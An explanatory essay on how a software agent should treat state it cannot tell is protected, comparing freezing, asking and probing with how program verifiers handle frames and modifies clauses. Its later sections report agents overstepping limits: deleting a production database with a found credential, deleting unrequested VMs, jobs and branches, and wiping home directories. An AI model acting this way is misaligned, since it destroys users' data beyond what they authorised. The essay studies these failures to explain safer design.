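# What an agent should do when it cannot tell which state holds something it must protect: freeze, ask or inspect

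## What does it mean not to know which state holds a protected thing?

A software agent is a program that takes a goal in ordinary language and pursues it by acting on a computer. It runs commands, edits files and changes databases, often with the same privileges as the person who started it. In current agents, a large language model chooses the steps. People often attach restrictions to the tasks they give an agent. For example, a user might ask it to free up some disk space but leave the customer records alone. The agent may understand this restriction and still be unable to comply, because nothing on the disk has to be named "customer records". The disk holds volumes, directories, tables and backup files, and the agent may be unable to tell which of them contain customer records without looking inside. It can leave alone everything it can't identify, ask the user, or look inside before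 it changes anything.

### Names and the state behind them

Customer records are an abstraction, something people talk and reason about without thinking about how a machine stores it. If a user forbids changes to an abstraction, it becomes a *protected abstraction*. Actions change *concrete state*, such as files, volumes, database rows and memory locations. The *representation mapping* is which concrete state implements which abstraction.

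Programmers rely on abstractions because listing every piece of state an operation might change is impractical. In *Data abstraction and information hiding*, Leino and Nelson give the example of the C function `putchar`, which only writes one character to the output. A list of everything that may change while it runs would have to include the input and output buffers, the internal state of the disk and network drivers, the device registers, and the disk and network themselves. The list would be long, but the bigger problem is that its entries aren't visible where the programmer declares the function, and exposing them would defeat the purpose of hiding them. So the specification mentions a single abstract variable, a sequence of bytes, and treats the rest as its representation. A user who writes "customer records" instead of listing forty table names is doing much the same.

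Leino and Nelson also distinguish two things that a designer may hide about an abstraction. One is the representation function, the rule for computing the abstract value from concrete variables. The other is the identity of those variables. An agent told to leave something alone doesn't need the function. For example, it doesn't need to know how the database encodes an invoice, but it does need to know which volumes the encoding occupies so that it can stay away from them.

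The *frame* is the part of the state that must stay unchanged while an agent carries out a task. The word comes from the frame problem, an old difficulty in logic-based artificial intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two formulas. Under one, painting an object gives it the colour of the paint; under the other, moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints a red object in the house blue and then moves it to the garden. Anybody would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden, but only its position follows from the formulas, because neither rules out that moving an object changes its colour. Extra formulas, called frame axioms, can rule this out, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N of them. Logicians wanted a default instead, the common sense law of inertia, which assumes that an action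 leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic doesn't allow such a default, because a new premise never removes an old conclusion, so researchers had to develop other logics before they had more or less solved the technical problem.

The law of inertia concerns what does stay the same and a user's restriction concerns what must, but both need a rule for anything nobody listed. An agent under a restriction must decide what to do with *unmapped state*, which is state it can neither assign to the protected abstraction nor rule out. The *default frame* is the rule that determines whether unmapped state counts as part of the frame. Program verifiers have their own default, based on the *modifies clause*, which lists what a procedure may change. Leino's *Data groups* proposes the *data group*, which can stand for a whole set of variables in that list.

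### Five volumes

Suppose a company's server is running out of room, and a user tells an agent to free 200 GB without touching customer records. The server has five volumes, which are sections of storage that an administrator can attach or delete as a unit. Deleting any one of them frees 100 GB.

| Volume | What the agent knows | What is in fact there |
|---|---|---|
| A | It created this volume itself | No customer records |
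| B | Nothing useful | No customer records |
| C | The label reads "staging" | The only copy of the older customer records |
| D | Nothing useful | No customer records |
| E | It holds customer records | The current customer records |

B, C and D are unmapped. The "staging" label on C is some evidence of what it holds, since staging normally means an environment where developers try out changes before release, and nobody is supposed to keep irreplaceable data there. But a label shows what someone once intended a volume for, which may not match what it holds now, so trusting it is a guess. In April 2026, an agent guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and it deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026).

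Volume C closely resembles a file in a test that Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They asked coding agents to tidy a directory of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, looked like a leftover but held the only copy of the production credentials. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents deleted `.env.old`. Qu and colleagues observe that users rarely list what is off-limits, so an agent has to infer it. In the case of the five volumes, the user did state the restriction, so the agent knows what it must protect, but it still doesn't know where that is.

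### The problem in sets

Let R be the set of concrete state that implements the protected abstraction. Let K be the part of R that the agent knows about, and U the unmapped state. Then

K ⊆ R ⊆ K ∪ U.

R contains everything the agent has identified, and anything else in R lies in the unmapped state. Here K = {E}, U = {B, C, D} and R = {C, E}. Volume A is in none of these sets.

The *write set* W of an action is all the concrete state that the action may change. If W ∩ R = ∅, the action leaves the customer records alone. That is the test the agent would like to apply, and it can't, because it doesn't have R. It has to make do with a test on K and U, and there are two obvious candidates:

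- *Freezing*, or deny-by-default, forbids any action whose write set meets K or U. It permits W only if W ∩ (K ∪ U) = ∅.
- Guessing forbids only actions whose write set meets K. It permits W whenever W ∩ K = ∅.

For all the agent knows, R could be E alone or E with any combination of B, C and D, which gives eight candidates. Freezing permits exactly the actions that would be safe under all eight. Guessing permits any action that would be safe under at least one, namely the convenient one in which R = K and no unmapped volume holds any records. Freezing therefore permits only safe actions but rules out some of them. Guessing permits every safe action, along with some unsafe ones.

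Under freezing, the agent may delete only A. That frees 100 GB, half of what the user asked for, so the task fails, even though deleting any two of A, B and D would have safely met the target. Under guessing, the agent may delete any of A, B, C and D. Six pairs of volumes reach the target of 200 GB, and three of those pairs include C. If the agent picks B and C, it frees exactly 200 GB and leaves E intact, but the older records are gone. In the agent's own bookkeeping, this looks the same as deleting B and D, because the free space is the same and the same test has passed. An agent that sensibly starts with A needs only one more volume, but if it then picks blindly, it has a one in three chance of deleting C, and if it goes by the label, it will pick C on purpose.

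Freezing can lead to *paralysis*, in which the agent fails a task or does it badly because the rule forbade harmless changes. Guessing can lead to *overreach*, in which the agent changes state that the user did not authorise it to change. Research on coding agents describes a closely related failure, usually called overeagerness. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) defines it as surprising and sometimes reckless action, beyond what a reasonable user would expect, in pursuit of the user's own goals. Qu and colleagues define it by effects. An action is overeager if it falls outside what the user explicitly or implicitly authorised and either writes something or reads from a listed sensitive location, such as a folder of access keys. Intentions that have no such effect don't count.

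These definitions can classify the deletion of volume C differently. A reasonable user who had forgotten about the older records might well expect a staging volume to be deleted, so under Lim and Neo's wording the deletion was arguably not overeager. It was still overreach, because it changed state that the user had put off-limits, and overreach doesn't depend on what anyone expected.

The formal statement makes two assumptions. The first is that R lies within K ∪ U, meaning that the agent has never wrongly ruled anything out. If another process had moved customer records onto A after the agent created it, freezing would still permit the deletion of A, and the records would be lost. The second is that any write to R counts as changing the records. This is stricter than necessary, since compressing C or rebuilding an index on it would preserve every record. But the agent would need the representation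 function to know which writes are harmless, so an agent that knows only where the records are must treat every write there as a change to them.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Not knowing R means not knowing the mapping. It is useful to distinguish this from two other things an agent may not know, because they are easily confused but have different remedies.

An agent may know what it would change but not whether the user would permit it. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, isolate this case with a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a carpet and dirties it, and the slower ones involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot has a complete model of how its actions change this world, but it doesn't know whether the user minds a dirty carpet. Zhang and colleagues sort the features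 of the world into free ones, which the robot knows it may change, locked ones, which it knows it may not, and unknown ones. The robot treats unknown features as locked until the user tells it otherwise. This is a form of freezing, and they point out that it might leave the robot with no way to reach the switch, or only one that the user finds needlessly inefficient.

Studying the carpet won't help the robot find out whether it may dirty it, because that depends on what the user wants. With volume C, the user has already ruled on customer records, but the agent doesn't know whether the disk holds any, and the user may not know either. A single volume can raise both problems in turn. If the agent looks into D and finds an engineer's old experiments, it learns that D holds no customer records but still doesn't know whether anyone would mind losing the experiments.

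Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a system that screens the actions of the company's coding agent, makes a similar distinction. An overeager agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve, for instance by deleting something it judged to be in the way. An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges how far its action reaches, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test one, or somebody else's branch of the code for its own. Deleting the engineer's experiments to make room would be overeager, whereas deleting C while sincerely believing that it holds only test data would be an honest mistake. An agent could make that mistake even if it cared a great deal about what the user wants.

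An agent may also be ignorant of effects, meaning that it does not know what its action will change. This problem goes back at least to the frame problem, where a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard also moves the spoon lying in the cup. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, and concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a command will do to the filesystem. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because an unquoted tilde stands for that directory on Unix-like systems. Knowing that the home directory was precious would not have prevented this, because the agent did not know that the command referred to it. In 68% of the cases where the reports show how the agent reacted to the harm, it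 carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

Freezing offers no protection here. The test W ∩ (K ∪ U) = ∅ is reliable only if W is the true write set, so an agent that underestimates W can pass the test and still destroy records. If deleting A also removed snapshots stored on C, even the most cautious agent would delete A and lose them. But better information about effects does not resolve the other kinds of ignorance. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that shows an agent what each command changed and lets it undo the change, and tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, they could see the changes but mistook them for part of the job.

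In the example of the five volumes, the agent's problem is mainly that it doesn't know the mapping, and it can do three things besides guess. *Freezing* means treating all unmapped state as part of the frame, so the agent deletes A and reports that it could go no further. *Clarification* means asking the user about the mapping or about permission before acting, for example whether B, C or D hold customer records and whether they may be deleted. *Probing* means inspecting the system to learn the mapping before changing anything, for example by listing the files on C and opening a few.

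## How do program verifiers treat state they cannot see?

A program verifier tries to prove, before a program runs, that the program will meet its specification. Verifiers usually check one procedure at a time, because programs are large and parts of them may not exist yet. So they constantly face a version of the agent's problem, where a procedure may change state that isn't visible from the code being checked. When a specification lists what a procedure may change, the procedure may change nothing else. People often call this freezing by default, but when the whole list is missing, only some tools forbid every change to existing state, while others allow any change.

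### How a modifies clause works

A specification normally has a precondition, which must hold when the procedure starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. A tutorial for OpenJML, a verifier for Java programs, uses two counters to show why these aren't enough. The method `increment1` adds one to `counter1`, and its postcondition states only that. Another method sets both counters to zero, calls `increment1`, and then asserts that `counter1` is 1 and that `counter2` is still 0. OpenJML proves the first assertion and rejects the second. The body of `increment1` never changes `counter2`, but the verifier checks the call using only the specification, which doesn't rule out a change to `counter2`.

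The programmer could add a postcondition that `counter2` keeps its value. That doesn't scale, because callers may see any number of other variables, some of them invisible to whoever wrote `increment1`. A modifies clause solves this by listing what may change. Leino and Nelson explain the clause as a kind of shorthand. In a program with variables x, y and z, a procedure with postcondition Q that modifies only x really promises

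Q ∧ y = y′ ∧ z = z′,

where a prime marks the value after the call. The expansion depends on who is reading. If the procedure's author could see only x and y, and a caller can also see z, the caller still gets to conclude that z is unchanged.

The verifier separately checks the procedure's body and the code that calls it, which different people have often written. Every write in the body must target a location listed in the procedure's clause, and any procedure the body calls may list only locations that are also in the caller's clause. When the verifier checks code that calls the procedure, it discards what it knew about the listed locations, keeps what it knew about all others, and assumes the procedure's postcondition. The method has *modular soundness* if passing these separate checks always guarantees that the whole program is correct.

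A verifier accepts a procedure body only if the procedure's modifies clause permits every location the body writes to. All other locations belong to the frame and must stay unchanged, so any location the programmer forgets to list is protected. A user's restriction, such as "Leave the customer records alone", instead lists what must not change, so anything the user forgets to mention is unprotected. Much of a verifier's caution comes from this difference in what people write down.

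### Fields that don't exist yet

Listing the variables a method may modify stops working when somebody extends the program. Leino illustrates this with an arcade game. The class `Sprite` represents anything that appears on the screen, and its method `updatePosition` may modify only the coordinates x and y. Another programmer then writes `Hero`, a subclass, which inherits everything in `Sprite` and can add data and replace methods. `Hero` adds the fields dx and dy for the hero's speed, and its version of `updatePosition` changes them as well as the coordinates. The inherited clause forbids this because it lists only x and y. The programmer who wrote `Sprite` could not have listed dx and dy, which did not exist yet, but adding such fields is the main reason for writing a subclass.

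Leino considers three repairs before offering his own. One is to let a subclass restate the specification more strictly. This is sound but doesn't help here, because a stricter specification permits fewer changes and `Hero` needs more. Another is to let a replacement method change any field that a subclass adds. This is also sound, but callers can then prove too little. In one of his examples, a method that draws an ageing monster checks that the monster's age isn't zero, calls `getStrength`, and divides the result by the age. The clause listing what `getStrength` may change is empty, but under this repair a subclass's version could still set the age to zero, so the verifier could no longer prove the division safe.

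The third repair, in which `Hero` extends the list for `updatePosition` with a clause naming dx and dy, looks better but can lead the verifier to approve a faulty program. Suppose a method `startNewLevel` sets the hero's speed to zero, calls the general `update` method, and is specified to end with the speed at zero. Since `update` calls `updatePosition`, the speed may well have changed by then. But nobody extended the list for `update`, so the verifier treats the speed as still zero.

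Leino's data groups attach the information to the fields instead of the methods. Here is a simplified version of his game, with a field `lives` added to show a refusal:

```
class Sprite {
  group position;
  int x in position;
  int y in position;
  void updatePosition() modifies position { }
}

class Hero extends Sprite {
  int dx in position;     // new field, joins the group
  int lives;              // new field, in no group

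  void updatePosition() {
    x = x + dx;           // allowed
    dx = dx + 1;          // allowed
    lives = lives - 1;    // error
  }
}
```

`Sprite` allows methods to modify the group `position`, and it was written before anyone knew everything the group would contain. `Hero` then declares `dx` to be part of `position`. That one declaration allows every method that may modify `position` to modify `dx` too.

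Groups can contain other groups, so the verifier computes what a clause permits by adding the members of each group in the clause, then the members of any groups among those, until there is nothing new to add. In Leino's full example, `position` belongs to a larger group, `attributes`, which `update` may modify. The verifier therefore infers that `update` may change the speed, and it reports the mistake in `startNewLevel`. The programmer can fix the mistake by setting the speed to zero after the call.

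Some members of a group may not be visible in the current part of the program, perhaps because nobody has written them yet. For each group, the verifier creates a *residue variable* that stands for all of these unseen members. The residue matters even when a group looks empty. For example, `Sprite` declares a group `drawState` with no members, and its `draw` method may modify that group. The verifier would reject a call to `draw` from `startNewLevel`, which may modify only `attributes`, because a future subclass might add members to `drawState`.

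### Caution in both directions

A programmer who wants to write to a location has to show that it belongs to a licensed group. A programmer who wants to rely on a location after a call has to show that it doesn't belong to one. Let M⁻ contain the locations that provably belong to the licensed groups and M⁺ all those that the verifier can't rule out, so that

M⁻ ⊆ M ⊆ M⁺.

A procedure's body passes only if W ⊆ M⁻, and a caller may treat a location as unchanged only if it lies outside M⁺. If a location is in M⁺ but not in M⁻, the procedure may not write to it, yet the caller must assume it may have changed. Both rules are safe whether or not the location actually belongs to the set that M⁻ and M⁺ bound.

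A freezing agent, as the previous section defined it, adopts only the first of these, so it can be very careful about its own writes and still lose data because it trusted an old observation. Suppose it looks into volume D, finds no customer records, and then runs an undocumented clean-up script that moves files between volumes. The script may have moved customer records onto D, so the agent should treat its earlier observation as out of date before it deletes the volume.

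Data groups make M⁻ and M⁺ coincide for fields that are in view. A field's declaration names its groups, so anyone who can see the field can also see which groups it belongs to. *Using data groups to specify and check side effects* (Leino, Poetzsch-Heffter and Zhou, 2002) points out that the verifier can therefore derive either that such a field is in a group or that it isn't. No module added later can change the answer. The residue covers the fields that are out of view.

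### When the mapping itself is out of view

Data groups grew out of an earlier device, the *abstraction dependency*. In a specification, concrete variables determine the value of an abstract variable such as "the position of the sprite". A dependency such as `depends position on x` records that `x` is part of the representation of `position`, without revealing the function that computes `position` from `x`. Earlier work, following C. A. R. Hoare's 1972 paper on data abstraction, had required all the concrete variables behind an abstraction to be in one module. Leino and Nelson found that this would have forced them to merge many small modules in the libraries they were checking, so they allowed the representation to span several modules.

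This freedom creates a danger much like the agent's. Suppose the abstract variable `position` and the concrete variable `x` are both visible in a module, but the declaration connecting them is not. If the module calls a procedure that may modify `position`, the verifier will wrongly treat `x` as unchanged. Leino therefore requires the dependency to be visible wherever the concrete variable is. Data groups satisfy this requirement automatically, because the declaration that introduces a field also names its groups.

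The Java Modeling Language (JML), a specification language for OpenJML and other tools, combines the two ideas. Its *model fields* exist only in specifications, and each also serves as a data group. An older JML manual advises programmers always to put the private fields that determine a public model field into that field's group. A clause that names the public field can then cover those private fields, which its readers can't see.

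With abstract variables, a procedure that may modify a concrete variable c but not the abstract variable a that depends on it may still change c, but only in ways that preserve the value of a. Like the permission to compress volume C, this permission is useful only if the verifier can compute a from c. A data group is just a set and has no value to preserve, so Leino dropped the constraint, and a procedure that may modify c can change it in any way.

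Leino and Nelson also define modular soundness precisely, and their definition works well as a test for agents. Code that passes the verifier with some modules in view must still pass when more modules come into view. Freezing passes this test, provided that what the agent learns is true, because learning more never takes a permission away. If the agent discovers that C holds customer records, C moves from U to K and remains off-limits. If it discovers that D holds none, D leaves U and the agent may delete it. Guessing fails the test because the discovery about C adds it to K and forbids a deletion that the rule previously allowed, which the agent may already have carried out.

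### Two names for the same state

Declared groups are not enough if one object can be reached under two names. For example, a stack often keeps its contents in a vector, which is a separate object. Leino and colleagues let the stack's programmer declare that the vector's state belongs to the stack's group `contents`. The field that points from the stack to the vector, here `vec`, is called a *pivot field*.

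Suppose that code in another module gets the vector from a procedure and calls it v. The code records the number of elements in v, pushes 3 onto the stack, and asserts that the number of elements in v hasn't changed. `vec` isn't visible from that module, so the verifier has nothing that connects v with the stack. If it doesn't assume that v is unchanged, it can prove very little about any program, because almost any object might be a hidden part of another. But that assumption is wrong here, because the push changed v.

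Leino and colleagues decided that the verifier should draw the convenient conclusion, and they banned the programs that would make it false. Their first ban is *pivot uniqueness*:

- A program may set a pivot field only to a newly created object or to null.
- It may not copy the value of a pivot field into a local variable or another field.
- It may pass the value to a procedure as a parameter, but the procedure may not store it.

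The procedure that handed out the vector is now illegal, so v can't be the stack's vector.

A procedure's parameters can still overlap in ways the verifier cannot see. For example, a procedure might receive a stack and a vector, with permission to modify the stack's contents. It could count the vector's elements, push 3 onto the stack, and assert that the count has not changed. The stack's own module can see `vec`, so it could call the procedure with a stack and that stack's own vector, and the assertion would fail. *Owner exclusion* forbids this call. If a procedure may modify a group, callers may not pass it an object that a pivot field refers to when that object's state belongs to the group. The verifier enforces this rule at every call, so it can assume inside the procedure that the stack and the vector are separate.

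Both rules depend on checking each write as it happens. A check at the end would miss a procedure that never reaches its end, and reasoning about the caller would then rely on an unverified guarantee.

The evidence that this works in practice was modest in 2002. Leino and colleagues tried their checker on small programs in a deliberately primitive language called oolong. On linked lists, where each element's group includes the group of the next element, the automatic prover sometimes ran forever, although the proof by hand took a few lines. The soundness argument doesn't rely on those trials, though it requires programmers to accept the bans.

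An agent's server can have the same problem. If an administrator had attached one disk under two names, unmapped volume B could be the same disk as volume E, and deleting B would destroy the current customer records. Freezing would prevent this because it forbids touching B. But if the second name belonged to something the agent had already cleared for deletion, its test would pass and the agent would delete the records. Leino and colleagues could outlaw such sharing because they were designing the language, but an agent has to work with the server as it is.

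### The frame rule

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, handles aliasing without banning it. It makes the person writing the proof state which pieces of memory are separate. The notation {P} C {Q} means that if P holds beforehand, the command C runs without a memory fault, and Q holds if it finishes. The formula x ↦ 1 describes a piece of memory consisting of a single cell, at address x, which contains 1. The formula P ∗ R describes memory that splits into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying P and the other satisfying R. The *frame rule*, which Instituto Superior Técnico's *Software Specification* teaches alongside Dafny's version of frames, then allows the step

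from {P} C {Q} to {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R},

as long as C doesn't assign to any program variable that R mentions.

A command that writes 2 into the cell at x turns x ↦ 1 into x ↦ 2. By the frame rule, it also turns x ↦ 1 ∗ y ↦ 1 into x ↦ 2 ∗ y ↦ 1, so the cell at y keeps its value. With an ordinary "and" in place of ∗, this step would be a mistake, because x and y might be the same address, and then the command would also change the value at y. The symbol ∗ excludes that case because one cell can't lie in both parts.

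The rule is sound because {P} C {Q} specifies C's result and also requires C to touch only the memory that P describes and any memory that C allocates itself. Touching anything else counts as a fault, even if it does no damage. R can therefore describe state that nobody had thought of when proving C correct, and the proof still holds in a much larger program. If a user gave an agent permission to touch only volumes A and B, the agent could work without learning where the customer records are. Whoever grants the permission would need the mapping instead, to know that A and B are separate from those records.

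In its basic form, separation logic requires permission even to read. An agent that followed this rule strictly couldn't open a file on D to see what was there, so it couldn't probe at all. Later versions have weaker permissions for shared reading, and practical verifiers tend to restrict reading less. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, methods may read any memory by default, while the mathematical functions used in specifications must declare any memory they read.

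### What if nobody wrote a clause?

The rules so far concern locations that a clause leaves out. The tools diverge when a procedure has no clause at all.

Dafny treats a missing `modifies` clause as an empty one, so the method may not change any object that existed before the call. It has no wildcard that would let a method modify everything. In JML, by contrast, an ordinary method with no specification may assign to anything, according to the current draft of the *Java Modeling Language (JML) Reference Manual* (Cok, Leavens and Ulbrich, 2026). Under the same draft, a method marked as pure may assign to nothing, and a method that overrides an inherited one also inherits its specification. Earlier versions of JML had a different default for an omitted clause, according to a footnote in an older manual.

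An assigns clause lists what a function may change, and verifiers for C differ in how they treat a missing one. ACSL is the specification language of Frama-C, a platform for analysing C code, and its manual does not define what a missing clause means. If the function has no body to examine, it might modify everything. If it has one, the tool is supposed to analyse the body and overestimate what the function changes. CBMC, another verifier for C, treats a missing clause in a function's contract as the empty set, according to CPROVER's *Assigns Clauses*.

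| Tool or language | What may change if the clause is missing | What a caller can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | No existing object | All existing objects are unchanged |
| JML, ordinary method with no specification | Anything | Almost nothing |
| JML, pure method | Nothing that existed before | All existing state is unchanged |
| ACSL, function without a body | Anything | Almost nothing |
| ACSL, function with a body | Whatever the tool's overestimate includes | Everything outside the overestimate |
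| CBMC, function contract | Nothing | All existing state is unchanged |

So only some verifiers freeze whatever the programmer failed to mention. Both defaults are sound because each keeps the two checks consistent, but they lead to errors in different places. Without a clause on `increment1`, Dafny's rule would produce an error inside `increment1`, at the line that changes the counter. JML's rule allows that line, and the error appears in the caller, where the verifier can no longer prove anything about `counter2`. Cok and colleagues describe their permissive defaults as sound but "too general to be useful", and advise programmers to write a real specification for any method that other code calls.

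JML's default lets an unspecified method change anything, but this also limits which methods can call it. A method may call another only if its own clause permits every change the other's clause permits, so a method that may change only `counter1` can't call an unspecified one. An agent that reasoned this way would assume that an undocumented command might change anything on the server and, under freezing, would not run it.

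When a procedure lists the locations it may change, the tools agree that it has no permission to change any others. They differ on how much a procedure may change when it has no list, a question that concerns the write set, which the previous section separated from the mapping. But none of them lets a caller assume that a location has kept its value when the procedure had permission to change it. Someone who cites verifiers as a precedent for freezing can fairly appeal to that restriction, but not to a universal rule about missing clauses.

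The manuals also differ on what counts as a change. Dafny counts every write, including one that stores the value already there or that the method undoes before it returns. ACSL counts a change only if the value is different at the end. If an agent copied the customer records off volume E, reformatted it and copied them back, it would violate its instructions under Dafny's rule but not under ACSL's. OpenJML also counts every write because, according to its tutorial, anyone can then check for violations without working out what values the program computes. The stricter rule also makes sense for an agent because it might crash before copying the records back.

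Program verifiers differ even in how they combine two clauses on the same method. If one clause permits i and j and another permits i and k, Dafny allows all three. OpenJML allows only i, because each clause has to hold on its own. A user who gives an agent two partial permissions in a conversation creates the same ambiguity, but no manual defines how to combine them.

### Objects that did not exist before

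Dafny's strict default has one exception, which is that a method may always modify the fields of an object created while the method was running. Leino and colleagues build the same exception into oolong's definition of a permitted write. A procedure may write to a location if the modifies clause includes that location, or if the object it belongs to did not exist when the procedure started. This is safe because no caller can have relied on the state of an object that did not exist yet. For the same reason, it seems harmless for the agent to delete volume A, which it created itself.

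The exception requires proof that the object is new. Dafny's help pages discuss a program that Dafny rejects, in which the `Main` method creates a wrapper object containing an array and then fills the array with numbers. When checking `Main`, Dafny can prove that the wrapper is new but not that the array is, because the wrapper's constructor might have used an existing array, and filling that would change another object's data. The array in this program is in fact new, so the rejection is a false alarm. The programmer can fix it by adding the line `ensures fresh(intarray)` to the constructor, which states that the constructor allocates a new array. Dafny then checks that the constructor does so.

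An agent can make the same mistake that Dafny guards against here. It may create a directory, attach somebody else's storage inside it, and then assume that the contents are new because the directory is new.

### Why verifiers can afford to be strict

The false alarm over the array did little harm. The program hadn't run, so nothing had gone wrong and nobody was waiting for its results. Dafny reported an error, and the programmer, who knew that the array was new, could state this in one line. Verifiers regularly reject correct programs, and people tolerate this because they can usually supply the missing fact and try again.

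Programmers can supply the mapping because they define it. A group contains whatever they put into it, so once the programmer who wrote `Hero` puts dx into `position`, dx belongs there. "Customer records", however, had a meaning before the company stored anything on disk, and its boundaries are unclear. An error log that happens to contain customers' addresses may or may not count. An engineer can't settle that by declaration if the user who gave the instruction meant something else.

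The verifier also checks what programmers declare. If a programmer declares that a constructor returns a fresh array but it returns an old one, the proof fails. No similar check enforces the label "staging" on volume C, so the storage system will accept customer records there as readily as test data.

A verifier's proof is also about the text of a program, so it covers every run until that text changes. But what the agent knows about the five volumes can go out of date while the agent is working.

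A company could make its servers more like the programs a verifier checks by requiring everyone who creates a volume to declare which protected groups it belongs to. It would also have to configure the storage system to reject undeclared volumes and any data that contradicts a declaration. Then U would be empty, and the agent could delete A and B and free its 200 GB without risk. On the current server, the agent can't add the missing declarations itself, because it doesn't know what B and D contain.

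## What happens when an agent acts on a guess?

An agent that deletes the wrong volume may destroy a company's data and have no way to restore it, whereas a verifier that rejects a correct program wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. PocketOS, the car rental software company mentioned earlier, faced the possibility of losing its data permanently when an agent deleted its production database.

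### The PocketOS deletion

The company's clients use its software for reservations, payments and customer profiles. The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on a storage volume at Railway, a cloud provider.

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day. He writes that the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment when it found a credential that didn't match, and decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, Railway's system required no confirmation, and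 the volume was gone nine seconds later. Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so Crane believed they were gone too. The newest backup he could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing his newest clients, but the restored database had no accounts for them.

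Crane also asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. It had not checked whether several environments shared the volume, or read Railway's documentation on this. It added that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution.

That reply is the only direct evidence that the agent was wrong about what the volume held, and it is weak. When a language model explains an earlier action, it writes new text to fit the conversation and may have no access to whatever produced the action. Crane also asked after a disaster, when a confession was the most likely answer. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises some scepticism for this reason. The explanation may well be right, but the agent would have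 sent the same request if it had never considered which environment the volume belonged to.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it, whereas the same action on the company's website took effect only after 48 hours. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful, but Abdelwahab says that tokens with narrower permissions existed and that Railway hadn't made it obvious which to choose.

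| Question | The founder's account | The agent's explanation | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent delete? | The production volume | A volume it had taken to be staging-only | A production volume |
| Had anyone asked it to? | No | No | No |
| Why did it do so? | To fix a mismatched credential | It guessed and didn't check | As a step towards fixing something unrelated |
| What happened to the backups? | They went with the volume | It didn't mention them | They only looked unavailable |

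Railway recovered the data. Crane announced this on 27 April, three days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

PocketOS apparently lost no data permanently, but the guess caused a weekend of disruption for the company and its clients. The agent deserves no credit for the data's survival, since it said nothing about Railway's off-site copies. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether anybody could get the data back.

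If the agent's explanation is accurate, it made a mapping error by assigning a volume that held production data to staging. It also lacked permission. If it had known exactly which volumes belonged to production, it might have deleted a staging volume instead, which nobody had asked for either.

A Railway customer had made a purer version of the mapping error eleven days earlier. According to the customer's post, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a database wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer deleted one of them, using the same type of request that the PocketOS agent later used, and it held the production data. The customer was entitled to delete a volume and obviously wanted to keep that data, but didn't know which volume it was on.

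### Wrong target or no permission?

The PocketOS deletion had elements of both failures that Anthropic distinguishes. If the agent believed that deleting the volume would affect only staging, that would be an honest mistake. But it also used a credential it happened to find, which is one of Anthropic's examples of overeagerness.

Two incidents that Anthropic adapted from its internal log are closer to the problem of the five volumes. In one, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a cluster of shared computers, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it, though it might have been somebody else's. In the other, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, wrote a pattern to match them, and issued a command to delete the matches. The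 user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

In both cases the user named what the agent should change, not what it should protect. Let T be the concrete state the user had in mind. The agent stays within its instructions if W ⊆ T, but it doesn't have T, so it substitutes an estimate, such as the job with the closest name. Anything in the estimate that lies outside T is something the user never gave it permission to change. When the user names something to protect, the test is W ∩ R = ∅, and the agent has to estimate R instead. To be safe, an agent should include in its estimate of T only what certainly belongs there, but include in its estimate of R everything that might. Both agents instead estimated T by including whatever looked plausible.

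OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety testing, reports that the model exceeds the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did. The security company NeuralTrust recounts an incident from the card in which the model had permission to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers). It couldn't find machines with those names, so it deleted three others without asking. The failed search was evidence that the model didn't know which machines the names referred to, and it could have stopped to ask the user one question.

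An agent can know what matters and still misjudge what its command will do. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 wiped users' home directories in "a handful" of cases. In all of them, the model had full access and no sandbox, a barrier that confines a program to part of a computer. It had been trying to overwrite a variable that names a directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake, and it closely resembles the earlier case in which an agent tried to delete a file named "~".

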